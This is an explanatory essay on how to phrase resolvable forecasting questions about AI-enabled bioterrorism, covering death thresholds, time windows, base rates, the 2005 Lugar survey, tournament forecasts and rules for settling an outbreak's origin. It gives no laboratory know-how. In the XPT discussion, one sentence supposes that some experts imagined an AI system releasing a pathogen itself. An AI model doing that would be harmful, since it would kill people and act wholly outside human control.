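# Turning AI-enabled bioterrorism risk into forecasting questions that can be resolved

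## What a forecasting question needs, and why AI bioterrorism claims were put in that form

Bioterrorism is the use of a virus, bacterium or toxin by people outside government to kill or frighten others. It has been rare, but in recent years AI developers and biosecurity researchers have argued over whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could make it more common by teaching skills that people otherwise learn over years in a laboratory. One way to make the argument precise is to ask a forecasting question, which names an event and a date clearly enough that someone can look up the answer afterwards. People reply with a probability, and the organisers can grade them once the answer is known.

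Forecasting questions appealed partly because people were frustrated with vague warnings. A warning of an AI-assisted attack that gives no date and no measure of severity can never be proved wrong, because a year without an attack is consistent with it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) judged the existing studies "nascent, often speculative in nature" and asked for more precise accounts of who would do what with which tool. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) counts clarity among the benefits of forecasts and cites an older complaint that writers on terrorism make vague predictions.

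The other reason was that weighing the cost of a safeguard against the harm it might prevent requires at least a rough probability of that harm. Several AI companies test their models for dangerous biological skills, and in 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. But a company can't tell from a test score whether to hold back a release or pay for more safeguards. In Righetti's example, even if we knew that an AI system enables 10% more science graduates to make an influenza virus, we still wouldn't know how much more likely a major epidemic is.

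### Rewriting one claim

The claim that AI could soon help terrorists cause a pandemic cannot be proved wrong as worded, because "could" is true of anything with a probability above zero. The question-writer can fix this by dropping "could" and asking for the probability, but must also replace "terrorists", "pandemic", "soon" and "help" with more precise terms.

A forecasting question about bioterrorism needs to specify who counts as the attacker. Righetti confines his analysis to "lone wolves", meaning one person or a group of up to five who take no direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. This excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, because more than five of its members worked on weapons. Adding a sixth plotter to an otherwise identical attack would therefore change the answer from yes to no. Other researchers drop the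 motive and ask about a human-caused epidemic, which is an outbreak that began when people released a pathogen, on purpose or by accident (the wording varies by study). Judges then don't have to establish intent, but a laboratory leak counts as a yes even though it involves no terrorist and quite possibly no AI.

The same choice changes the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before and is where most forecasters start. Terrorists have never caused an epidemic, so the count for a question about terrorists is zero. If the question also covers accidents, the count may be one, because Righetti lists the 1977 "Russian flu" as a potential accidental release.

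A forecasting question about a pandemic must state how many deaths count as one. Righetti's threshold is more than 10,000 excess deaths (deaths above the number statisticians would expect in normal times) within three years, from a pathogen that spreads between people. An anthrax attack would therefore not count, however many people it killed. The Forecasting Research Institute set the threshold at 100,000 deaths in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). If everything else is equal, any outbreak that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one, so the lower threshold must get an equal or higher probability. Two forecasters using different thresholds can therefore give quite different probabilities without disagreeing.

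"Soon" becomes a window. A steady risk of 1% a year comes to almost 10% over a decade, so a probability without its window means very little. The writer also has to say what must fall inside the window. If somebody releases a virus in November 2028, most of the deaths may come in 2029. The claim now reads:

> Will people release a pathogen during 2028, on purpose or by accident, that causes more than 100,000 deaths within three years of its release?

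A forecasting question about a bioterrorist attack can include AI by resolving yes only if AI helped the attacker. Researchers call this help uplift, the improvement in what people can do with an AI system over what they can do without it, so measuring it requires a good comparison. Soice and colleagues (2023) reported that chatbots could widen access to dangerous pathogens, but Peppin and colleagues point out that the study had no comparison group using the internet alone. A 2024 study by Mouton and colleagues at the RAND Corporation included such a group, and the teams with a language model did not write significantly better attack plans. After a real attack there would be no comparison group, so investigators might find the attacker's chat logs and still not know whether he could have carried out the attack without AI.

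The other way is to leave AI out of the event and put it in a condition. A conditional forecast is the probability of an event on the assumption that some other stated thing has happened, say that an AI system has passed a particular virology test by the end of 2027. Write E for the epidemic and C for the condition, and a consistent forecaster's numbers have to satisfy

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(not C) × P(E given not C).

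Someone who puts the chance of the epidemic at 1% overall, and at 4% if AI passes the test, implies that AI has at most a 25% chance of passing. People can check each other's reasoning this way. But they can't treat the gap between the two numbers as the effect of AI, because a world where AI passes the test early may also differ in other ways, such as having cheaper laboratory equipment. And if AI never passes, nobody can score the 4% forecast.

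Somebody still has to announce the answer. A finished version might run:

> Will a pathogen that people release during 2028, on purpose or by accident, kill more than 100,000 people within three years of its release? The answer is yes if, by the end of 2033, the World Health Organization publishes a death estimate above 100,000 and a finding that the outbreak began with a human release. If it publishes the estimate but no finding on the origin, three epidemiologists whom the organisers chose in advance will vote. The answer is then yes if at least two of them think a human release is more likely than not, and otherwise no.

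These written rules are the resolution criteria, and the World Health Organization is the resolution source, the body whose statement settles the question. The last two sentences of the rules change the probability. If they were deleted and silence counted as a no, forecasters would have to estimate the chance that an epidemic happens *and* that an international body blames someone for it in time. A forecaster who expected governments to hide a leak would then give a lower number, even if they thought a leak was just as likely. This is a practical problem, as scientists still dispute the origin of Covid-19.

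The finished question may not be answered until 2033, so organisers also use proxy questions about something that can be observed sooner and that stands in for the event of real interest. A proxy is useful only with an estimate of how far its result should move the main forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the proxy was a randomized controlled trial (one that assigns participants to groups by chance) of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. Forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. A repeat could show whether the uplift is fivefold, but the doubled likelihood would still be the forecasters' judgement.

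### The Lugar survey of 2005

Experts were estimating the probability of such attacks long before chatbots existed. In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security, and 85 replied. The survey's best-known result is an estimated 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years.

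Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, asked about each kind of weapon separately. For biology, he asked for the probability, over five years, of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities". The median answer was 10% and the average was 19.7%. He did not ask for a combined probability. The 50% figure comes from his own summary, where he writes that the responses suggest a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70% over ten. He shows no calculation, but he warns that one cannot simply compound the four answers because the risks are not independent.

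In a paper for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) examined the survey and reported that no combination of its averages or medians produces the published figures of 50% over five years and 70% over ten. The medians do come close, however. The five-year medians were 10% for a nuclear attack, 10% for a biological one, 15% for a chemical one and 25% for a dirty bomb. If the four were independent, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75), or about 48%. The same calculation with the ten-year medians gives 67%. These results round to the published figures, so the summary may rest on a calculation that its own text rules out. The dirty bomb contributes the most to the total, and its question required only that the attack affect "a major portion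 of a city", not that it kill anyone.

Lugar's biological question specified a time window but little else that a forecasting question needs. Booker and colleagues object that he left "major" and "numerous" undefined. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and a respondent could fairly have counted that as numerous or not. Lugar also didn't say who would decide whether an attack qualified. Answers ranged from 0 to 89%, and Booker and colleagues argue that sharper wording would have brought them closer together. It might have, but respondents also disagreed about how likely an attack was. Lugar's nuclear question concerned "an attack involving a nuclear explosion", which leaves little to interpret, and answers still ranged from 0 to 100%.

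Later accounts misstated what the figures meant. CBS News reported that the experts had "concluded" the combined chance was 50%, and Righetti also gives the 50% as the experts' own estimate. The literature appendix to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) lists a headline that turned the ten-year figure for all four weapons into a 70% chance of a *nuclear* terrorist act, and an academic paper that changed the location of the nuclear attack from anywhere in the world to the United States. Lugar had said that his survey was not a scientific poll. Even so, of the 119 documents that Booker and colleagues found citing it, 105 used it without faulting its method outright, though 15 of those expressed some doubt.

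None of the attacks had happened when Booker and colleagues wrote, and they call the experts' predictive record poor. For the biological question, that seems too harsh on the group, since a median forecast of 10% implies a 90% chance of no such attack, and none occurred. The criticism is fairer for the three respondents who answered above 75%. As the five-year window was closing, one of the 85 experts had already called the group's findings pessimistic in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009).

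Some critics thought the exercise was hopeless. Raymond Juzaitis, then at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told a congressional hearing that there were "too many human factors involved" for this kind of calculation. Better wording does not resolve his objection, because written criteria let people check a forecast but don't help the forecaster know what terrorists will do.

### Who answers, and the forecasts since 2022

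Lugar polled only specialists whose opinions he valued. In a *Wall Street Journal* article that Baxter and colleagues reproduce, Carl Bialik argued that such people tend to overstate the danger because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. Later studies kept the experts in biology or security and added superforecasters, generalists who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. It is uncertain whether that skill carries over to rare catastrophes, because hardly any questions about them have reached their resolution date.

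Most of the current numbers come from a few efforts. In 2022 experts and superforecasters debated engineered pandemics and other catastrophes in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023. For its 2025 study the Institute recruited 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI systems reached several stated capabilities. Righetti's model, also from 2025, splits a lone-wolf attack into stages, from the number of people with the relevant skills to the number of deaths, and estimates each one. In the survey on the laboratory trial run by a group called Active Site, most forecasters slightly lowered their outbreak forecasts for 2028 after seeing the results. Public platforms have also hosted related questions. In 2016 Metaculus, a site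 where anyone can enter a forecast, opened one on a significant bioterror attack by 2020.

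## Death thresholds and time windows

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, only 14 of whom specialised in biological risk. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts eight graduate students among the 14. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Replying to a reader of Williams's post, the organisers said they would expect these experts to be more worried than people at an ordinary health security conference.

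Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and they could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of argument, and finally let teams read what the others had written. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks*, reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. On some questions they also rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers, which could be scored without waiting until 2100. Few people changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

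Fourteen of the tournament's 59 questions were about biology, and the table gives the median answers on epidemics and weapons. For weapons and laboratory leaks, participants forecast an expected number of events, so that a leak of disputed origin could count as a fraction of an event.

| Event | By end of | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen that escaped from a laboratory kills more than 1,000 people | 2050 | 0.68 events | 0.5 events |
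| Non-state actor's bioweapon kills more than 1,000 | 2050 | 1 event | 2 events |
| State's bioweapon kills more than 1,000 | 2050 | 1 event | 1.4 events |
| Non-state actor's bioweapon kills more than 100,000 | 2050 | 0.038 events | 0 events |
| State's bioweapon kills more than 100,000 | 2050 | 0.15 events | 0 events |
| Genetically engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
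| | 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| | 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Non-engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.5% | 1% |
| | 2050 | 1.7% | 5% |
| | 2100 | 3.6% | 8.1% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Non-engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
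| Non-engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

An expected number of one doesn't mean that an attack is certain. If attacks arrive independently and at a steady rate, an expected number m implies a 1 − e^(−m) chance of at least one. The superforecasters' 1 then comes to 63%, and the experts' 2 to 86%. Those are high figures for a non-state attack with more than 1,000 deaths, because Williams knows of no case, even a suspected one, in which a non-state actor killed that many people with a biological weapon. (The organisers counted as non-state any person or group without a direct official affiliation to a government, so the category runs from lone individuals to large terrorist organisations.)

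The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. The median expert expected no weapon to kill 100,000 people by 2050, but put an 8% chance on an engineered pathogen killing 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, by the same year. Both answers could hold if the deaths came from an accident with an engineered virus. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates to particular routes, or that experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself. Some experts may also have given the most likely number of attacks when asked for the expected number. Someone who sees a 5% chance of one attack should answer 0.05, but zero is the more natural answer. Also, 11 of the 14 biology questions were optional, so different experts may have answered different ones. The tournament's record doesn't show which group to believe either, since the two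 did about equally well on the 38 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute could grade by mid-2025.

The organisers kept the last four questions in the table out of the main tournament. They feared that written arguments about how a pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity would produce information hazards, meaning ideas that could help an attacker. Participants answered these questions without giving reasons, in surveys before and after the tournament. The precaution was reasonable, but it means that nobody can examine the reasoning behind the widest gap in the table, the hundredfold difference over the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters lowered their estimate of that risk about tenfold and the experts raised theirs slightly. Only seven biorisk experts completed the second survey, so their median is the fourth-highest of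 seven answers.

Estimates of tiny probabilities also depend on the format in which people give them. When the organisers asked members of the public to give the probability of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, the estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. An Institute employee commenting on the announcement thought the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, but the organisers had not tested this.

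### What counts as a precedent

Teams usually started from a base rate, then argued about which events to count. For weapons, they could count only confirmed, successful attacks, or add attempts and suspected attacks, or even cases where someone would have used a weapon if they could have obtained one. For leaks, they could count only confirmed escapes, or include suspected escapes and near misses.

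Most forecasters counted only events that would have resolved the question as yes, which gave them a base rate of zero for most of the weapons questions. The exception was the question about a state attack with at least 1,000 deaths, for which they usually counted Japan's use of biological weapons against China in the Second World War. Some went back further, to colonists who used smallpox against Indigenous peoples, or to the siege of Caffa in 1346. A few writers have blamed that siege for bringing the Black Death to Europe, though Williams cites several sources that cast doubt on that claim. If it were true, the siege would be by far the deadliest biological attack in history.

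The strict count is the right one for a question about deaths, since the number of attempts doesn't measure how often attacks kill thousands. But a count of zero constrains the forecast only loosely. If the true risk were 0.3% a year, there would be a 79% chance of seeing no event in 80 years. Even at 3% a year, the chance would be about 9%. The historical record is therefore evidence against a very high estimate, but it can't help anyone choose between 0.3% and 0.03%.

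There is more historical data for natural epidemics, but forecasts were still well below what that history implies. Teams estimated the past frequency of a pathogen killing 1% of humanity within five years at 0.1% to 0.5% a year, most often 0.3% to 0.35%. Several teams noted that this extrapolates to a 20–24% chance by 2100. The medians in the table are 3.6% and 8.1%, largely because forecasters thought that vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance had made past frequency a poor predictor.

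### Where to set the death toll

Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* finds only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. The other incidents it lists killed nobody: a *Salmonella* attack meant to influence a local election, a release of crop-eating flies in California and two attempts to send ricin by post. The threshold of 100,000 deaths in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* is 20,000 times the five deaths from the anthrax letters. A repeat of any known bioterrorist attack would fall short of that threshold, Righetti's 10,000 excess deaths and the tournament's 1,000 deaths, so all three questions would still resolve no.

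Setting the threshold at one death would give more yes answers to learn from, but the question would mostly be about poisoned letters and contaminated food, and someone who forecasts those well may know little about epidemics. The high thresholds limit the question to the kind of event that worries people, but mean waiting a very long time for a yes.

Raising the threshold also changes who the likely attacker is. Superforecasters expected equal numbers of state and non-state attacks with more than 1,000 deaths. When the threshold rose to 100,000, they expected about 26 times fewer non-state attacks but only about seven times fewer state attacks, which left four state attacks for every non-state one. A question about 100,000 deaths that doesn't specify the attacker may therefore be largely a question about governments. This matters for AI because a chatbot that teaches laboratory skills to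 beginners should add less to a state weapons programme that already employs virologists.

The probability of passing a death threshold doesn't measure how many people would die. An outbreak with 110,000 deaths and one with 50 million both count as a yes. Clancy ran into this problem when he tried to weigh the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered pandemics. He needed average deaths, so he had to assume that pandemics killing between 1% and 10% of humanity kill 2% on average, and those killing between 10% and 99.9% kill 20%. On his reading of the tournament, experts expect dangerous biotechnology to add almost 20 times as much to annual mortality as superforecasters do, but the two groups' median probabilities of an engineered pathogen killing 1% of humanity by 2100 differ by a factor of only 2.6. Most of their disagreement is about how bad the worst pandemics would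 be, which a question with a single threshold doesn't capture.

In his central scenario, Righetti estimates that AI raises the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone wolf from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the extra 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, 140 times his threshold of 10,000. So although an outbreak with 10,001 deaths would qualify, much larger ones account for most of the expected harm.

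### Counting the deaths and the damage

Health authorities have recorded around seven million deaths from Covid-19, and 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* notes that many estimates are far higher. Clancy cites one by *The Economist* of about 10 million excess deaths in 2021 alone. Recorded deaths leave out people who died without a test or a death certificate that named the disease. Excess deaths include them and people who died because hospitals were full, but the count depends on a statistical model of how many people would have died anyway.

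The choice between recorded and excess deaths would not have mattered for Covid-19 at any of the thresholds used so far, because both counts are far above 100,000 and far below 1% of humanity. It would matter for a smaller outbreak. If authorities recorded 60,000 deaths and the true toll was 120,000, a question with a threshold of 100,000 would resolve no using recorded deaths and yes using excess deaths.

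However, excess deaths are a poor measure of small outbreaks. Roughly 60 million people die in the world every year, so 10,000 extra deaths would add less than 0.02% to the total, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Statisticians could detect them if they all occurred in one city within a month. If they were spread over many countries and three years, someone would in practice have to count the cases to apply Righetti's threshold, and that count could again miss people who died without a diagnosis.

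A question-writer can also add a damages clause, so that the answer is yes at, say, 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damages. Because either one is enough, the clause can only raise the probability of a yes. By how much depends on the cost of an outbreak per death. CTC Sentinel (2022), West Point's terrorism journal, quotes an International Monetary Fund estimate that Covid-19 would cost the world economy $12.5 trillion through 2024. With seven million recorded deaths, that is about $1.8 million per death. An outbreak with the same cost per death would have cost only $180 billion by the time it had killed 100,000 people, which is below the $1 trillion threshold, so the clause would not change the answer.

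If someone released a frightening virus and governments contained it quickly but at enormous expense, the event would still matter. A question with only a death threshold would resolve no if the response kept deaths below that threshold. The damages clause covers some of these cases.

But the question writer must then define damages. Righetti values his 12,000 expected deaths at about $100 billion, or $8.3 million each. If the resolver counted deaths at that rate, about 120,000 of them would reach $1 trillion without any economic loss, and the clause would add almost nothing to the death threshold. If only lost output counts, someone must still separate the losses caused by the outbreak from those caused by lockdowns, or decide to count them together.

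### Accidents and unmodified pathogens

The tournament's organisers asked about leaks and weapons separately, but the 2025 study combined them in one event, a "human-caused epidemic", so its forecasts don't show how much of the risk comes from accidents. If we add the tournament's medians for events with more than 1,000 deaths, leaks make up about a quarter of the superforecasters' total and an eighth of the experts'. These shares are only a rough guide because medians don't strictly add up, and the organisers didn't ask about leaks at 100,000 deaths.

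The share of the risk that comes from accidents affects what the study implies about AI. With more capable AI, the median expert's estimate rose fivefold, from 0.3% a year to 1.5%. If half of the 0.3% came from accidents and AI did not change that risk, the risk of a deliberate epidemic would have to rise ninefold, from 0.15% to 1.35%. The combined figure is also consistent with AI increasing accidents, for instance by encouraging more beginners to work with viruses, in which case the risk of a deliberate epidemic would rise less.

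The tournament's questions about the death of 1% of humanity instead separate genetically engineered pathogens from non-engineered ones. Clancy describes the non-engineered pathogens as naturally occurring, and Williams calls them natural. But a terrorist or a careless technician who released an unmodified virus from a freezer would also cause a non-engineered pandemic. The supposedly natural figure therefore includes some human-caused risk that the engineered figure leaves out.

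### What has to happen inside the window

The 2025 study asked about an epidemic "in 2028". On its own, that phrase could refer to the date of the release or of the 100,000th death. Suppose that an epidemic takes six months to kill 100,000 people, and that a release is equally likely at any time of year. If only the release must fall in 2028, the question covers releases from January to December of that year, but if only the 100,000th death must fall in 2028, it covers releases from July 2027 to June 2028. These two readings give the same probability when the risk is steady. If AI is making attacks easier every month, the second reading gives a lower probability because it covers an earlier period. If both the release and the 100,000th death must fall in 2028, only releases in the first half of the year count, which roughly halves the probability.

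It seems best to date an attack by when the biological agent is released, since the release is what a safeguard might prevent. The organisers then have to allow time for any resulting deaths to occur. Righetti allows three years, so a question about attacks in 2028 could not resolve to "no" with certainty until the end of 2031.

The tournament's five-year period instead sets how quickly the deaths must occur, and the deadline of 2030, 2050 or 2100 sets the date by which they must occur. A disease that killed 2% of humanity at an even pace over 20 years would never count, because only 0.5% would die in any five years. An engineered virus released in late 2050 would probably miss the 2050 deadline, no matter how many people it later killed.

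### Converting an annual risk into a longer one

The 2025 study gives a risk for a single year and the tournament gives risks over decades, so readers often want to convert one into the other. If the probability of an event is p each year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The probability of at least one event is therefore

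P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With an annual probability of p = 0.3%, the probability of at least one epidemic is 1 − 0.997^5, or 1.5%, over five years and 1 − 0.997^75, or 20.2%, over 75 years. Multiplying 0.3% by the number of years works well for five years but gives 22.5% for 75, which is too high because it counts futures with epidemics in two different years twice.

The formula behind the 20% figure assumes that the risk is the same every year. The experts in the 2025 study did not endorse that figure. They gave 0.3% for 2028 alone, and many of them thought that AI could change the risk. If the risk stayed at 0.3% for five years and then rose to 1.5% for the next 70, the 75-year probability would be 66%. If it stayed at 0.3% for 20 years and then fell to 0.05% for the remaining 55 because defences improved, the probability would be 8%.

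Forecasts for several dates can show how a risk changes over time. Clancy calculated this from the tournament's median forecasts for an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity. The experts' medians were 1.22% by 2030 and 8% by 2050, which implies a 93.1% chance (0.92 ÷ 0.9878) of getting through the 20 years in between without such an event, or a risk of 0.35% a year. The same method gives 0.18% a year before 2030 and 0.05% a year after 2050. Someone who had only the 2100 figure and assumed a constant risk would get about 0.14% a year and put the chance by 2050 at under 4%, less than half the experts' 8%.

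Clancy takes the rise and fall as weak evidence of a dangerous period around mid-century, but notes that the changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the medians. The fall after 2050 could also occur because people don't raise their estimates enough when a question covers an extra 50 years, which would produce the same pattern as a belief that the danger will pass.

Even if the risk is constant, the formula can mislead because it treats p as known. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that attacks on this scale are practically impossible, and a 10% chance that they are feasible and happen at a rate of 3% a year. Her probability for the first year is 0.3%, the same as the median expert's. Over 75 years it is only 9%, less than half of the formula's 20%, because each year without an attack makes it more likely that such attacks are impossible. An organiser who checked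 her two answers against the formula would wrongly conclude that they were inconsistent.

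## Establishing that an outbreak was engineered or deliberate

Once an outbreak passes the death threshold, the organisers have to decide how it began, which can take much longer than counting the dead. Covid-19 had killed 100,000 people by April 2020, but in late 2026 governments and scientists still disagree about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory.

Questions about an outbreak's origin often combine three findings: that people engineered the pathogen, that people released it, and that they released it on purpose. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody had engineered. In 1984 members of a religious commune deliberately contaminated salad bars in Oregon with an ordinary strain of *Salmonella*. If a researcher caught a modified influenza virus at work and passed it on, the virus would be engineered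 and the release accidental. Some human-caused outbreaks involve neither an attack nor a leak. In 1955 a manufacturer failed to kill the poliovirus in several batches of its vaccine, and both vaccinated children and their contacts caught polio.

Even "released" needs a definition. Suppose a scientist catches a bat virus while collecting samples in a cave and starts a pandemic. That would be a yes under the definitions in *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), by the forecasting company Good Judgment, because they count it as a research accident. It would be a no for RAND Forecasting Initiative's *[Experimental] Did COVID-19 originate in a lab in Wuhan, China?* (2021), because the organisers ruled that a laboratory employee infected by an animal in the field would not count.

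### Three rules for settling the origin

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting programme, published an unusually detailed resolution rule in *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025). The question covers epidemics in people, animals and plants before 1 January 2030. The crowd's forecast in late 2025 was 7%, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*.

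The organisers first ask whether an engineered organism caused the disease. The release can be accidental or deliberate, but a pathogen that already exists in the same form outside laboratories doesn't count. They then look for a broad scientific consensus on the cause and require at least two declarations from a list of sources. A credible admission by the party responsible, such as the laboratory that leaked the pathogen, is enough without any declarations. Because forensic evidence may be inconclusive, the organisers accept a finding by reputable sources that human bioengineering is "highly likely" to have caused the event, rather than requiring proof.

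The engineering requirement excludes much of what people fear from AI. If an attacker learned from a chatbot how to grow an unmodified virus and killed a million people with it, the question would resolve no. Smallpox is a harder case because the exclusion doesn't cover a virus that survives only in laboratories, but a stolen sample wouldn't be engineered either. Other parts of the rule are broad. A forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site pointed out that the question could resolve yes if an influenza virus with one mutated gene infected a researcher and spread. The same forecaster thought the criterion for plants, which requires an announcement of "a new plant disease outbreak", was vague enough to cover many other scenarios.

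According to Williams, the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament would ask a panel of experts, for every outbreak with at least 1,000 deaths, how likely it was that the pathogen escaped from a laboratory. If the experts say 30%, the outbreak adds 0.3 to the number of events. This avoids a yes-or-no finding, which a small change in the experts' estimate could flip if the estimate was close to 50%.

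Small probabilities can add up to a large total over many outbreaks. Suppose one outbreak a year kills more than 1,000 people, and the panel gives each a 2% chance of having come from a laboratory. Over the 28 years to 2050, those probabilities would add up to 0.56 events even if no leak were ever confirmed, which is close to the tournament's median forecasts of 0.5 and 0.68. If the panel is right on average, 0.56 is a fair estimate of the number of leaks, but people are bad at telling 2% from 0.2%, and at 0.2% the total would be 0.056.

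The simplest resolution rule is to wait for a named agency's finding, and Metaculus has tried several versions of it on Covid-19. To resolve yes, Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) required two public health agencies to claim that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Metaculus' *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations support* (2021) required a majority of US intelligence organisations to favour a laboratory origin. Both questions resolved no.

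Metaculus' *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021) was worded more loosely. Forecasters gave it a 37% chance, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous in December 2021. By then the FBI had judged, with moderate confidence, that a laboratory incident was more likely. The word "conclude" leaves unclear whether such a judgment counts, which may be why the question had no clear answer.

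### The rules applied to four outbreaks

To compare the rules, suppose that for each outbreak below, organisers had asked only whether people released the pathogen, on purpose or by accident. If they had also required the pathogen to be engineered, as the RAND question does, Sverdlovsk, Oregon and the anthrax letters would all resolve no, however good the evidence of a release. The named agency is the health authority of the country where the outbreak began. No panel judged any of these cases, so the panel entries are guesses, except for the five-year figure for Covid-19, which comes from Good Judgment's forecast.

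| Outbreak | Rule | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Two declarations or an admission | No | Yes only if two US agencies suffice | Yes only if two US agencies suffice |
| | Expert panel | Middling | Middling | Middling, perhaps lower |
| | Named agency | No | No | No |
| Oregon, 1984 | Two declarations or an admission | No | Yes | Yes |
| | Expert panel | Low | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
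| | Named agency | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Two declarations or an admission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Expert panel | Close to 1 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| | Named agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covid-19, 2019 | Two declarations or an admission | No | No | Due December 2029 |
| | Expert panel | Low | About 0.25 | Due December 2029 |
| | Named agency | No | No | Due December 2029 |

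At least 66 people died in the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. In 1980, American officials publicly said they suspected the military laboratory. Other US agencies later agreed, but they relied on much the same intelligence, so two American declarations would not have been independent. In 1988, Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States and persuaded some prominent scientists there. A panel might therefore have given a leak a lower probability ten years after the outbreak than one year after it.

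In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief during the outbreak, acknowledged that the military was responsible. Two years later, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Yeltsin's statement would have satisfied RAND's admission clause, but it came 13 years after the release.

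A *Salmonella* outbreak in Oregon made 751 people ill in September and October 1984. Health investigators considered sabotage, found no good evidence of it, and suggested that infected food handlers could have spread the bacteria. In early 1985, a congressman accused the Rajneeshee commune of causing the outbreak, and he was right. A rule that always prefers health officials to politicians would have given the wrong answer at that time.

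In September 1985 the commune's leader publicly accused some of his former aides, and in October investigators found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory. Two of those aides pleaded guilty in 1986. The answer to a question with a one-year limit would have depended on a difference of a few weeks, and on whether an accusation by the group's leader counts as an admission by the group. The named-agency entries are unclear because federal scientists helped match the strains in 1985, but health officials didn't publish their full account in a medical journal until 1997, so whether the answer was yes after five years depends on what counts as a finding.

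It was obvious within weeks that the anthrax letters were an attack, because the envelopes contained threatening notes as well as spores. Identifying the attacker was much harder. The FBI needed seven years to build a mainly circumstantial case against Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, according to Scientific American's *Lab-Leak Intelligence Reports Aren’t Scientific Conclusions*. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, and the FBI closed the case in 2010. In 2011, a National Research Council committee found the genetic evidence consistent with the FBI's account, but said that science alone could not establish where the spores came from.

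The delay matters for any question that specifies the type of attacker, such as Righetti's question about a lone wolf. Nobody could have said after one year, or even five, whether the letters qualified. After ten years, the answer would have been yes if the question named the FBI as the deciding agency. It would probably have been no if the organisers required two declarations, because the committee assessed the science and not Ivins's guilt.

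If the FBI was right, the attacker was a government employee acting on his own. Read literally, the tournament's definition of a non-state actor would still exclude him because of his official affiliation.

The intelligence agencies' disagreement over the origin of Covid-19 is the best test of the two-declaration rule. Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos* quotes a National Intelligence Council memo of 17 January 2025 reporting that the CIA had joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in thinking a research-related incident more likely. Four other agencies and the Council still favoured natural contact with an animal. The FBI had moderate confidence in its view. The CIA and the Department of Energy had low confidence, a label analysts use when their information is fragmentary, poorly corroborated or of doubtful reliability.

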